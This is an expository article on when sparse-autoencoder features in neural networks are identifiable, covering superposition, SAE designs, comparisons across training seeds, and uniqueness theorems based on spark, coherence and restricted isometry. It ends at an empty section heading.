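# When Can a Sparse-Autoencoder Feature Be Treated as a Real Unit? Sparsity, Variation in the Data and Causal Sufficiency as Conditions for Identifiability

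## What a sparse autoencoder does and why its features may not be unique

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one. It rewrites each snapshot of that activity as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. Researchers call each direction a feature, and many features respond to something a person can name, such as percent signs or adverbs of frequency. SAEs are a standard tool of mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks compute their outputs. Researchers do not yet know whether the features belong to the network under study or only to one training run of the SAE. Features are identifiable if the data and the training objective determine them uniquely, apart from harmless changes such as reordering. Otherwise, different sets of features can be equally good, and chance determines which one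 a researcher gets.

### Activations, directions and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token at each layer as a list of numbers called an activation vector. The vector has 512 entries in Pythia-70M, one of the small models studied in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart et al., 2023). Image models hold a similar vector for each patch of a picture. Interpreting the entries one at a time often fails because a single neuron may be polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several unrelated things.

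Work on SAEs therefore starts from directions instead of single entries. Under the linear representation hypothesis, each concept corresponds to a fixed direction in the space of activation vectors, and the vector for an input is roughly the sum of the directions of the concepts present, each scaled by its strength. For example, the vector for a French contract should be near the sum of the "French" and "legal text" directions. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a strong version of the hypothesis, which covers all concepts, from a weak one, which covers only some. The weak version has decent support: simple linear classifiers can detect many concepts from activation vectors, and adding a direction often changes a model's behaviour in the expected way. The evidence against the strong version is that networks sometimes spread a feature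 over several interacting subspaces or rely on nonlinear combinations.

A 512-dimensional space has room for at most 512 mutually perpendicular directions, and a language model presumably represents far more concepts than that. According to the superposition hypothesis, the network stores more concepts than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. This causes interference, because a readout along one direction also picks up part of whatever lies along its neighbours. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of three unit vectors in a plane, 120 degrees apart, each representing one concept. If one concept is present at strength *t*, the readout along its own direction is *t* and the other two readouts are −*t*/2, so setting negative values to zero recovers all three strengths exactly. If all three concepts are present at equal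 strength, their vectors sum to zero, the same result as when none is present. Overlapping storage therefore works as long as few concepts are present at once.

Superposition is the usual reason for training an SAE, but researchers dispute it. Barez and colleagues stress that it remains a hypothesis for large language models, partly because polysemantic neurons can also appear in layers with enough neurons for every feature. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of the neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main function, if positive and negative activations count separately. Cammarata calls this essay, from the interpretability company Goodfire, a working hypothesis. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases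 they sampled. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons give as sparse a description as SAE features do. These results concern the neurons of a model's feed-forward layers, where the network applies a nonlinear function to each neuron separately, so the individual axes are meaningful. The residual stream, the running total that all layers read from and add to, has no such axes, so splitting it into parts still requires some way of choosing directions.

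### Encoder, sparsifier and decoder

SAEs address a mathematical problem called sparse dictionary learning, which is decades older than language models. In the 1990s, neuroscientists used it to represent each natural image as a combination of a few basic patterns, and found that the patterns resembled the responses of cells in the visual cortex. Cunningham and colleagues were among the first to apply it to a language model. They assumed that every activation vector is a sum of a few unknown "ground truth" features, and looked for a dictionary in which each of those features has a close counterpart. Many researchers hoped to list every feature in a model this way, and SAEs grew quickly. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained one with 16 million features on GPT-4. That ambition has since faded, and *Interpretability team priorities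 update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes how Anthropic's team has moved from trying to decompose models fully towards safety work with nearer-term benefits.

An SAE processes an activation vector *x* in three steps. The encoder multiplies *x* by a matrix and adds offsets, which gives one score per feature, usually with many more features than *x* has entries. The sparsifier, σ below, sets most of the scores to zero, and the mostly zero list *z* that remains is the code. The decoder then multiplies each coefficient in the code by its atom, a learned direction, and adds up the results:

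*z* = σ(*W*(*x* − *b*) + *c*)

*x̂* = *b* + *z*₁*a*₁ + *z*₂*a*₂ + … + *z*ₙ*a*ₙ

Here *b* and *c* are learned offsets, and the atoms *a*₁ to *a*ₙ form the dictionary. Training adjusts all of these numbers to make the squared distance ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² between *x* and its reconstruction *x̂* small. An SAE feature is one atom together with its coefficient across inputs, and training does not require the larger network to use that feature.

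The early SAEs used ReLU as the sparsifier, a function that sets negative scores to zero and leaves positive ones alone. That is not enough to make the code sparse, so the loss carries a penalty:

loss = ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ(*z*₁ + *z*₂ + … + *z*ₙ)

The sum in brackets is the L1 norm of the code, and λ sets the weight of this penalty. Counting the nonzero coefficients would measure sparsity more directly, but the count stays the same under small changes to a coefficient, so gradient-based training cannot minimize it. With the L1 penalty, halving every coefficient and doubling every atom would reduce the penalty without changing the reconstruction or making the code sparser, so researchers usually fix each atom's length at one. The penalty also reduces the coefficients of features that are clearly present, an effect known as shrinkage.

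A TopK SAE, the type Gao and colleagues used, keeps the *k* largest scores and sets the rest to zero. Its loss is the reconstruction error alone, with no penalty and so no shrinkage, and the researcher sets the sparsity level *k* directly instead of tuning λ until the code looks sparse enough. (JumpReLU, another common choice, learns a separate threshold for each feature and leaves scores above it unchanged.)

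### One input worked by hand

Suppose we have a two-dimensional activation vector *x* = (3, 4) and a dictionary of three atoms: *a*₁ = (1, 0), *a*₂ = (0, 1) and *a*₃ = (0.6, 0.8). Suppose also that, after inspecting the inputs, we have labelled them "French", "legal text" and "French legal text". If the encoder scores each atom by its dot product with *x*, with all offsets at zero, the scores are 3, 4 and 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5.

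A TopK SAE with *k* = 1 keeps only the largest score, 5. The decoder returns 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4), a perfect reconstruction from one atom. A ReLU SAE with the same encoder would keep all three scores, since all are positive, and return (6, 8), twice the input. The scores of 3 and 4 are interference, because *a*₁ and *a*₂ overlap with *a*₃, and a trained ReLU encoder needs negative offsets or different weights to suppress them. Even without interference, the sparsity penalty would make the reconstruction slightly too small, an effect called shrinkage. With λ = 1 and only *a*₃ in use at strength *s*, the loss is (5 − *s*)² + *s*, which is lowest at *s* = 4.5 and gives a reconstruction of (2.7, 3.6).

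The same input has a second exact code, 3 × *a*₁ + 4 × *a*₂. Its coefficients sum to 7, against 5 for the code that uses *a*₃ alone, so an L1 penalty is lower for the single atom. A TopK loss with *k* = 2 is zero for both codes. If another training run had produced a dictionary with (0.8, −0.6) in place of *a*₃, that dictionary would also reconstruct this input perfectly with *k* = 2, using "French" and "legal text", but a researcher who inspected it would find no feature for French legal text. One input is not enough to determine which dictionary is right, though a large and varied collection might be. The identifiability of SAE features depends on when such a collection is enough.

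### Comparing features from two dictionaries

To check whether two training runs produced the same features, we first have to pair the features up, because they have no natural order. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) points out that shuffling an SAE's features makes its weights look quite different but doesn't change the function it computes. Similarity is usually measured by the cosine between two atoms, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. Many studies count a cosine of 0.7 or above as a match. In two dimensions this is a weak test, since "legal text" and "French legal text" in the example above would match with a cosine of 0.8. In 512 dimensions, the cosine between two random directions typically has an absolute value of about 0.04, so a cosine of 0.7 is very unlikely to arise by chance.

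Paulo and Belrose use the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity, to match each feature with exactly one partner in the other SAE. They do this once with the atoms and once with the encoder's weights, and count a feature as shared only if both pairings give it the same partner and both cosine similarities are at least 0.7. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) instead matches each feature to the nearest atom in the other dictionary, which takes less computation but lets several features share a partner. This could inflate the count, but it makes little difference in practice. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their matching with the Hungarian algorithm, the two sets of matched features overlapped by 97.8%.

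Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, report the average absolute cosine over all matched pairs and apply no threshold. Their score can't be read as the share of features that match, because an average of 0.8 could mean that every pair agrees fairly well, or that four fifths agree perfectly and the rest are unrelated.

All of these comparisons look at weights, and two features with nearly the same atom can still fire on different inputs. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, working with image models, adds a comparison of the codes. Let *c* be the cosine of the two atoms, ρ the cosine of the two features' coefficients across all tokens, and *r* the ratio of their overall strengths. The squared difference between what the two features add to the layer, relative to the size of what the original feature adds, is then

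1 + *r*² − 2*rc*ρ

The mismatch is zero only if the atoms, the firing patterns and the strengths all agree. Li treats a value of at most 0.25 as near agreement. Two features of equal strength with a nearly perfect atom cosine of 0.96 but a code cosine of only 0.5 have a mismatch of 1.04, which is larger than the original contribution. At the customary threshold, an atom cosine of 0.7, the mismatch is still 0.51 even with identical firing patterns and the most favourable ratio of strengths. Two features that pass this threshold are therefore recognisably related, but they may still differ substantially.

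### Readable features and repeatable features

Training an SAE always produces a dictionary, whether or not the network contains separate features to find. Gao and colleagues note that, in the extreme case, an SAE with unlimited atoms and *k* = 1 could give every possible direction its own atom and reconstruct everything perfectly while revealing no structure. Low reconstruction error and high sparsity are therefore weak evidence that the atoms correspond to separate features in the network.

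A readable label is weaker evidence that a feature is a real unit than it may seem. Paulo and Belrose had a language model label each feature, then scored the label from 0 to 1 by how well it separated passages that activate the feature from passages that do not. One feature, for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, scored 0.865. The matching feature in an SAE that differed only in its random seed had a cosine similarity of 0.10 with it and activated on single characters inside longer words. Features that recur across many seeds get better labels on average, so a good label is some evidence, but many well-labelled features appeared in one training run and not in the next. Gerasimov and colleagues also cite work in which SAEs trained on randomly initialised language models, which have learned nothing, still produced features with plausible labels.

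In the largest model Paulo and Belrose tested, two training runs with different seeds shared only 30% of their features. They attribute this instability to the loss having many local minima where training can settle. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) argues on theoretical grounds that different training runs should be expected to produce different dictionaries.

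Researchers have tried to resolve this non-uniqueness with three conditions. Sparsity requires that each input use only a few atoms, which rules out most of the other dictionaries that would fit the data. Variation across distributions requires that features occur in different combinations and strengths in different data, so that features that always occur together in one dataset can occur separately in another. Causal sufficiency, in the sense used for single features, requires that setting a feature to some value be enough to produce the effect a researcher attributes to it.

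"Causal sufficiency" has an older, different meaning in causal inference, the branch of statistics concerned with cause and effect. There, a set of measured variables is causally sufficient if no unmeasured variable influences two or more of them. Neither meaning implies the other. For example, turning up a "legal text" feature might be enough to make a model write like a lawyer, even though some unmeasured property of the input, such as the website it came from, influences both that feature and the one for French.

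## What it means for features to be identifiable

A quantity is identifiable if unlimited data and the stated assumptions would leave only one possible value for it. For an SAE, the quantity is the dictionary and its codes, ignoring harmless differences such as the order of the atoms. Solutions that fit the evidence equally well form an equivalence class. How researchers can use the features depends on how much the members of that class have in common.

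### Three kinds of equivalence class

Suppose two codes, *z* and *z*′, describe the same activations equally well. In the best case, they differ only in the order and scale of their entries. Each feature in one code then has an exact counterpart in the other, so a researcher can label it, monitor when it fires, count it, or set it to zero, and get the same result with either code. Unless the atoms' lengths are fixed, each feature's scale is arbitrary, so raw strengths can be compared only within a single feature.

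A weaker result is recovery up to a subspace. One dictionary might contain atoms for French and Spanish, and another might contain two different atoms that span the same plane. A researcher can still measure how much of an activation vector lies in that plane, or remove that part, and get the same result with either dictionary. But this doesn't support the claim that the model has one feature for French and another for Spanish, since other pairs of axes in the plane fit equally well.

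The weakest of the three is recovery up to any invertible linear map, *z*′ = *Mz*. This is enough for linear classifiers. If a weighted sum of the entries of *z* detects French, some other weighted sum of the entries of *z*′ gives exactly the same number. It isn't enough for interpreting single features, because *M* can mix every feature with every other, and the number of nonzero entries, the distances and the angles can all change. (Rotations and reflections are an intermediate case that preserves distances and angles, so searches for similar inputs also carry over.)

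In real networks, how closely two representations match depends on the class of maps allowed between them. Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning*, took two independently trained copies of the language model Pythia-160M and fitted the best map from one copy's representations to the other's. The average error, relative to the diameter of the representation space, was 0.219 when they allowed only a reordering of the coordinates, 0.150 with a rotation, and 0.131 with any linear map. The two copies' representations are therefore more alike as whole spaces than coordinate by coordinate.

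### Why good reconstruction is not enough

Let *A* be the matrix whose columns are the atoms, so that the decoder computes *Az* (ignoring its offset). Choose any invertible matrix *M*, multiply the code by it, and multiply the dictionary by its inverse:

(*AM*⁻¹)(*Mz*) = *Az*

The two changes cancel, so every reconstruction stays the same. If reconstruction error is the only criterion, the code is therefore identifiable at best up to an invertible linear map. Shi and colleagues likewise argue that, in dictionary learning generally, accurate reconstruction is not enough to distinguish between different latent explanations of the same data.

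Sparsity rules out most of these maps. Rotating the code (3, 0) by 45 degrees gives about (2.1, 2.1), which uses two features instead of one, whereas reordering and rescaling never change the number of active features. But this depends on the data. If two features are always active together, a map that mixes only those two can leave every code as sparse as before. An SAE's encoder may also be too simple to produce *Mz*, which rules out some alternatives because of the encoder's limits and not because of anything in the network under study.

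Another possible requirement is that the concepts vary independently. This is the basis of independent component analysis (ICA), a method for separating mixed signals. ICA can identify the concepts up to order, sign and scale if the mixing is linear, there are no more concepts than dimensions, and at most one concept has a Gaussian distribution. Multiple Gaussian concepts are a problem because independent Gaussians of equal variance form a round cloud of points, which looks the same after any rotation.

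Independence constrains the sources much less when the mixing is nonlinear. *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction* (Squires and Ravikumar, 2026) traces this to work on nonlinear ICA by Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1999), who assumed that the mixing function could be any smooth invertible function and that the only evidence was independent samples. Under these assumptions, there are always infinitely many ways to transform the data into independent components, and most of them mix the original sources together.

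Locatello and colleagues proved a related theorem in 2019 about disentanglement, the attempt to learn one variable for each factor behind the data. They assumed at least two independent factors with a joint probability density, and a learner who sees only unlabelled examples. Infinitely many one-to-one maps then make every new variable depend on every original factor but leave the joint distribution unchanged, so the new variables are also independent. One such map transforms each factor to have a standard Gaussian distribution, rotates the result, and reverses the first transformation. A decoder that undoes the whole map before generating the data will produce the same data, so the learner cannot tell from any number of examples which variables are the original factors.

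These two results don't apply directly to SAEs. Most entries of a sparse code are exactly zero, so the code has no density of the kind Locatello and colleagues assume. The construction also generally needs a nonlinear decoder, while an SAE's decoder is linear. But the results do show that a flexible model and unlabelled data are not enough for identifiability, even with independence. Any guarantee for SAEs has to come from the restrictions on the decoder and the code.

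### Latent-concept generative models

Squires and Ravikumar put these cases into one framework, using a latent-concept generative model with two parts. The concept distribution *Q* describes which concepts occur, how strongly, and in what combinations. The mixing rule *K* describes how a set of concepts produces an activation vector, possibly with some randomness. Together they determine the distribution of activation vectors, which is all that a researcher observes. They also determine, by Bayes' rule, how probable each set of concepts is given an activation vector. In an SAE, the decoder corresponds to *K*, and the encoder is a fast approximation to this inference from activation vectors to concepts.

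Two models can predict the same observations and still contain different concepts. Squires and Ravikumar give an example with two possible activations, *u* and *v*, each occurring half the time. In one model, concept *a* occurs in three quarters of cases and produces *u* two thirds of the time and *v* otherwise, while concept *b* occurs in the remaining quarter and always produces *v*. In the other model, concepts *c* and *d* are equally common, *c* always produces *u* and *d* always produces *v*. Both models predict the observed frequencies exactly. But on seeing *v*, a researcher using the first model should think *a* and *b* equally likely, while a researcher using the second should be certain of *d*, so the models differ in more than how they label the concepts.

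In this framework, a model is identifiable within a class of models if every model in the class that produces the same activations differs from it only in ways we have agreed to ignore. The claim "SAE features are identifiable" is therefore incomplete until someone specifies the class.

Their main theorem turns the search for competitors into a comparison of two lists. One list contains the transformations of the concepts that turn *Q* into another permitted distribution. The other contains the transformations that a change to another permitted mixing rule can cancel. An alternative explanation needs a transformation that appears on both lists, so if the lists share only reorderings and rescalings, the model is identifiable up to those. (The theorem requires every permitted mixing rule to be continuous and one-to-one, apart from well-behaved noise.)

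In independent component analysis (ICA), if the mixing rule can be any one-to-one linear map, changing it can cancel the effect of any invertible linear transformation of the concepts on the data. If the concepts must be independent and have unit variance, rotations and reflections are the only transformations that can meet this requirement and still be cancelled. Excluding Gaussian concepts as well leaves only reorderings and sign changes.

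With a linear decoder and at most *k* concepts active on each input, a dictionary is identifiable up to the order and scale of its atoms if every set of 2*k* atoms is linearly independent. Standard SAE training doesn't enforce this condition. Squires and Ravikumar suggest checking it after training. An exact check is infeasible for a large dictionary, but tests that need less computation can sometimes confirm that the condition holds. Even then, the dictionary is unique only among dictionaries that also meet the condition. The theorem also assumes that some model in the class matches the activations exactly. Real SAEs always leave some error, and Squires and Ravikumar list identifiability under such a mismatch as an open problem.

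### Agreement between runs and agreement with the truth

Nelson, Fumero and colleagues distinguish two senses of "identifiable". Both concern the parameter settings that minimise a model's expected loss. The model is statistically identifiable if any two of these settings give the same representations up to the agreed changes, and nearly so if the representations then differ by at most some tolerance ε. It is structurally identifiable if the representations from every such setting match the variables that generated the data, up to the same changes and tolerance.

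Structural identifiability implies statistical identifiability. Suppose two training runs each learn features within ε of the true ones, up to order and sign. Reordering features and changing their signs preserves distances, so the two sets of features are within 2ε of each other, again up to order and sign. If repeated training gives substantially different features, then at least one run has not recovered the true features, assuming that a single true set exists.

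Reproducible features can still be wrong, because a method can make the same mistake every time. Principal component analysis, for example, describes data using perpendicular directions of greatest variation. If two concepts have directions 60 degrees apart, and their strengths are uncorrelated and equally variable, it will return the directions of their sum and difference in every run, up to sign, rather than the directions of the concepts themselves. An SAE that always merged "French" and "legal text" into a single feature would also be reproducible but wrong.

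Researchers can check statistical identifiability on any network by training it twice, but to check structural identifiability they need to know the true variables. Nelson, Fumero and colleagues therefore tested it on four image datasets with known factors. They trained ordinary autoencoders and applied ICA to the learned variables. The average score for how far each learned variable encodes only one true factor rose from 0.39 to 0.65. Researchers can't compute this score for a language model's activations, because nobody has a list of the concepts that generated them.

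### Can linearity and sparsity together recover the true concepts?

One could try to establish structural identifiability by argument instead of measurement. *From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025) argues in two main steps that a network's representations are a linear function of the concepts behind its data, and that sparse coding can then recover those concepts.

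The linear step relies on a theorem by Reizinger and colleagues about networks trained to classify. The theorem assumes that hidden variables generate the data through an unknown nonlinear function and that the classes form clusters in a particular way. Under these assumptions, a network that reaches the lowest possible classification loss has in effect undone the nonlinearity, so its representation is a linear function of the hidden variables.

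The sparse step comes from compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse signals from few measurements. If at most *K* of *N* concepts are present at once, *K* log(*N*/*K*) dimensions are enough to recover them, up to a constant factor. For a million concepts with at most 100 present at once, this is about 920 dimensions before applying the constant factor, and large language models have several thousand. If both steps held for the same network, its true concepts would be recoverable up to reordering and rescaling.

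The linear theorem assumes as many dimensions as concepts, as Klindt and colleagues acknowledge. But the reason for using sparse coding was that networks seem to have far more concepts than dimensions. An invertible linear map between equal numbers of concepts and dimensions compresses nothing. If there are more concepts than dimensions, the theorem doesn't apply, and linearity is again an assumption. The two steps also make different assumptions about the values concepts take. The theorem assumes they lie on the surface of a sphere, where typically all of them are nonzero at once, but compressed sensing needs nearly all of them to be zero, so no single setting satisfies the assumptions of both steps.

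Linearity might still hold empirically. Klindt and colleagues found that a network's vectors for an image of an elephant and an image of a pink ball added up to approximately its vector for an image of both. Across ten such examples, the effect was statistically significant in the network's representations but not in the raw pixels. This is decent evidence of approximate linearity for simple combinations of objects. They also describe a case where pure addition must fail. A blue triangle with a red square involves the same four concepts as a blue square with a red triangle, so adding the concept vectors gives the same result for both scenes. A network that can tell the scenes apart must therefore represent more than the sum.

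The sparse step also has a gap when applied to SAEs. Compressed sensing assumes that the directions are known and the decoding procedure can be as complex as necessary. An SAE has to learn the directions, and Klindt and colleagues cite a proof that its simple encoder falls short of the best possible recovery. So if representations are linear and concepts are sparse, the two-step argument gives a reason to expect that sparse coding could find the right features, but it doesn't show that SAEs find them.

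### Stable dictionaries and stable codes

The statistical notion is easier to test. In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson and colleagues adapt it to SAEs. Take two SAEs trained independently on the same distribution, with encoders *f* and *f*′ and dictionaries *A* and *A*′. The SAE is nearly identifiable if, in the limit of unlimited data, there is a signed permutation Π (a reordering that may also flip signs) for which

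‖*f*(*x*) − Π*f*′(*x*)‖ ≤ ε₁ for almost every input *x*, and

‖*A* − *A*′Πᵀ‖ ≤ ε₂.

The same reordering has to work for both the codes and the atoms. Rescaling isn't allowed because every atom has length one. The definition sets no upper limit on the tolerances ε₁ and ε₂, so any two SAEs with bounded codes would satisfy it if the tolerances were large enough. A claim of near-identifiability therefore means little unless it includes their values.

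The two inequalities are separate requirements, and a stable dictionary doesn't guarantee stable codes. For example, a dictionary could contain the atoms (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8). The activation vector (7, 7) then equals both 7 × (1, 0) + 7 × (0, 1) and 5 × (0.8, 0.6) + 5 × (0.6, 0.8). Both codes reconstruct the vector exactly with two atoms, but they have no atom in common.

Nelson and colleagues generalise this example in an impossibility theorem. For any sparsity level *k* from 2 up to the dimension of the activations, there is a dictionary that leaves the choice of atoms ambiguous. Given any continuous encoder that uses at most *k* atoms per input and reconstructs the data to within some tolerance, another continuous encoder meets the same tolerance with the same dictionary but activates different atoms on some inputs. The proof places two pairs of atoms in one plane,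 as above. Either pair can produce any point in the plane, so an encoder can switch between them without changing the reconstruction. The theorem requires the data to make some use of this plane.

This is an existence result about a very unusual dictionary. All its atoms lie in a space of only *k* dimensions, so with *k* = 40 and 768-dimensional activations, it could not reconstruct anything in the other 728 dimensions. Some of the alternative codes also need negative coefficients, which an ordinary TopK SAE doesn't allow. The theorem therefore shows that a stable dictionary doesn't guarantee stable codes, but it doesn't show how often codes are ambiguous in practice.

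Experiments confirm that different training runs can learn similar dictionaries but activate different features on the same input. In one synthetic test by Nelson and colleagues, matched atoms from different runs had an average cosine similarity of 0.935, but the sets of active features overlapped by only 49%. When they kept the same dictionaries and replaced the encoder with a slower search algorithm, the overlap rose to 91%, so most of the disagreement in that test came from the encoders rather than the dictionaries.

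If a code is ambiguous, so is a researcher's explanation of an input based on it. In the first worked example, the dictionary has three atoms, "French" at (1, 0), "legal text" at (0, 1) and "French legal text" at (0.6, 0.8). Suppose the activation vector is now (1.6, 0.8). One exact code is 1 × "French" plus 1 × "French legal text", and another is 1.6 × "French" plus 0.8 × "legal text". Both have zero error and use two features, so the usual criteria give no reason to prefer either, which is the choosing problem. The two explanations here are at least compatible, because the labels reflect how the atoms are related. But labels in a real dictionary are imperfect, and an atom that is nearly a combination of two others may have a label with no obvious connection to theirs. The same activation vector could then have two unrelated explanations.

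Using whichever code the encoder produces only moves the arbitrary choice to an earlier stage, because another encoder trained for the same dictionary might produce the other code. A researcher could instead prefer the code with the smallest sum of coefficients, which in this example is the one with "French legal text" (2 against 2.4). Other tie-breakers are just as reasonable and don't always pick the same code. For example, a code with coefficients 1.8 and 0.1 has a smaller sum than one with coefficients 1 and 1, but a larger sum of squares. One could also choose the code that takes the fewest bits to describe, given how strongly each feature usually fires. Each of these rules would give a definite answer, but we would need some further reason to think that the answer describes the network.

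If the dictionary allows only one sparse code for each input, no rule for choosing between codes is needed. Whether it does depends on the geometry of the atoms. One sufficient condition is restricted isometry, which requires the atoms in any small set to be nearly perpendicular to one another.

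## Sparsity: when a decomposition into few features is unique

If we already have the right dictionary, whether an activation vector's sparse code is unique depends on the dictionary's spark, the smallest number of its atoms that are linearly dependent. Atoms are linearly dependent if some weighted sum of them, with weights that are not all zero, equals zero. If the spark is greater than 2*k*, no vector has two different codes that use at most *k* atoms each, because subtracting one code from the other would leave a weighted sum of at most 2*k* atoms equal to zero. If the spark is 2*k* or less, some vector has two such codes. To find them, we can take a dependence among at most 2*k* atoms, split its terms into two groups of at most *k*, and move one group to the other side of the equation. The two sides are then different codes for the same vector.

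### Three atoms in a plane

Take the atoms *a*₁ = (1, 0), *a*₂ = (0, 1) and *a*₃ = (1, 1)/√2. No two of them are parallel, but *a*₁ + *a*₂ = √2 *a*₃, so the spark is 3. One-atom codes are unique, because 2 × 1 is less than 3. Two-atom codes are not, because 2 × 2 is more than 3. The vector (2, 1), for example, has three of them:

- 2*a*₁ + *a*₂
- *a*₁ + √2 *a*₃
- −*a*₂ + 2√2 *a*₃

ReLU and ordinary TopK SAEs allow only non-negative coefficients, which rules out the code with −*a*₂ but leaves the other two.

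In some dictionaries, requiring non-negative coefficients removes the ambiguity completely. Three unit vectors 120 degrees apart also have a spark of 3, but they add up to zero, so two codes give the same vector only if they differ by the same amount in all three coefficients. A non-negative code with at most two atoms has at least one zero coefficient. Adding a positive amount to every coefficient would make all three positive, and subtracting one would make the zero negative. Every vector in the plane therefore has exactly one non-negative code with at most two atoms. For SAEs with non-negative codes, the spark condition is sufficient but stricter than necessary.

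### Coherence and restricted isometry

Checking the spark condition one set at a time for 4,096 atoms and *k* = 40 would mean testing about 10¹⁷⁰ sets of 80 atoms. Garfinkle and Hillar (2016) point out in *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation* that checking it is NP-hard in general. They also show that almost every dictionary satisfies the condition, provided the activations have at least 2*k* dimensions. But the condition is a weak guarantee, because two atoms a thousandth of a degree apart are still linearly independent, and with any noise in the data, nobody could tell which of the two was active.

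Coherence (μ) measures how close the atoms come to this. It is the largest absolute cosine between any two of them. Any *s* atoms are linearly independent if μ(*s* − 1) < 1, so codes with at most *k* atoms are unique if μ(2*k* − 1) < 1. *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency* (Wang, Quach and colleagues, 2025) gives a looser condition, μ(*k* − 1) < 1, but the example above contradicts it. There μ is about 0.71, which satisfies the looser condition for *k* = 2, yet (2, 1) has several two-atom codes.

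Coherence is easy to compute but too strict a test for SAEs. With *k* = 40, it would have to be below 1/79, or about 0.013, to guarantee unique codes. By the Welch bound, any 4,096 atoms in 768 dimensions include a pair with an absolute cosine of at least 0.033, so coherence cannot guarantee unique codes beyond *k* = 15. The test treats every pair of atoms as if it were the worst one, so a dictionary that fails it may still have unique codes.

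The restricted isometry property considers whole sets of atoms instead of pairs. A dictionary *A* has this property at level δ if, for every code *z* with at most a given number of nonzero entries,

(1 − δ)‖*z*‖² ≤ ‖*Az*‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖*z*‖²

For codes with *k* atoms to be unique, this has to hold for up to 2*k* nonzero entries, with δ below 1. Two different codes then can't have the same reconstruction. The property also limits the effect of errors. If the reconstructions of two codes are η apart, the codes are at most η/√(1 − δ) apart. For a pair of atoms with cosine *c*, the smallest possible δ is |*c*|. At a cosine of 0.95, a small change in the activation vector can therefore change the code by about 4.5 times as much.

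### When the dictionary is also unknown

Researchers who train an SAE have to find the atoms as well as the codes. Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, proved that enough sparse data can determine both. Let *d* be the number of atoms, and let (*d* choose *k*) be the number of ways to pick *k* of them. Hillar and Sommer showed how to construct a set of

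*k* × (*d* choose *k*)²

codes, each with at most *k* nonzero entries, that works for every dictionary of *d* atoms with a spark above 2*k*. If such a dictionary turns these codes into activation vectors, then any other dictionary of *d* atoms that reproduces the vectors exactly, with at most *k* atoms each, is the same up to order and scale. Song and colleagues adapted the theorem to SAEs in a slightly weaker form that requires both dictionaries to satisfy the spark condition. The original requires it only of the dictionary that generated the data.

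The proof relies on counting. The data contain *k* × (*d* choose *k*) vectors for each combination of *k* true atoms. A rival dictionary has only (*d* choose *k*) combinations to encode them, so at least *k* of these vectors must share one combination. Those *k* vectors span the same subspace as the *k* true atoms, so the *k* rival atoms that encode them must span it too. This holds for every combination of true atoms, and the intersections of these subspaces determine the individual atoms. With *k* = 2, for example, the plane of *a*₁ and *a*₂ meets the plane of *a*₁ and *a*₃ only along the line through *a*₁.

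With *d* = 16 and *k* = 3, there are 560 combinations, and the theorem requires 3 × 560² = 940,800 codes. Song and colleagues tested a case of this size. They drew 16 random atoms in 8 dimensions, generated 50,000 vectors by adding three randomly chosen atoms with Gaussian coefficients, and trained SAEs with 16 features. The average absolute cosine between matched learned and true atoms was 0.97 for a TopK SAE with the correct *k*, and 0.63 for a standard ReLU SAE with an L1 penalty. In 8 dimensions, the closest of 16 random directions to a given atom has an absolute cosine above 0.6 about three quarters of the time, so 0.63 is probably not far above chance.

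The experiment used about a nineteenth of the data the theorem requires, so that version doesn't cover it. Another theorem by Hillar and Sommer roughly does. They showed that if the coefficients are random, *k* + 1 codes for each combination are enough with probability one, which makes 2,240 codes here. If the combinations are random too, 2,240/β codes are enough with probability at least 1 − β, which is at least 95% for 50,000 codes. They assumed coefficients spread evenly between 0 and 1, but the argument should also work for Gaussian ones. The data therefore almost certainly had only one exact sparse solution. The TopK SAE came close to it, but the standard SAE, trained on the same data, did not. Uniqueness depends on the data and the permitted solutions, and it doesn't ensure that a particular training method finds the solution.

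These counts grow extremely fast. There are more than 10⁹⁶ ways to choose 40 atoms out of 4,096, so no training set could contain them all. Garfinkle and Hillar proved that *d* well-chosen combinations are enough, for instance every run of *k* neighbouring atoms after arranging all the atoms in a circle. But their theorem needs more than (*k* − 1) × (*d* choose *k*) codes for each combination, which gives a total of 17,936 for the small example and a number still impossibly large for a real SAE. These numbers are sufficient but not necessary, so real data might determine a dictionary with far fewer examples, though the theorems don't establish that.

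Garfinkle and Hillar also allowed for noise and for a learned dictionary that is somewhat too large. Below a certain noise level, the error in the recovered atoms is at most proportional to the noise. If the dictionary is too large, the theorem guarantees the recovery of only some of the true atoms. Suppose there are 16 true atoms, *k* = 3, and the data contain only the neighbouring combinations. A learned dictionary of 17 atoms must then include at least 14 of the true ones, and a dictionary of 20 must include at least 8. With 24 atoms, the theorem no longer guarantees that any are recovered.

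### What a one-layer encoder can compute

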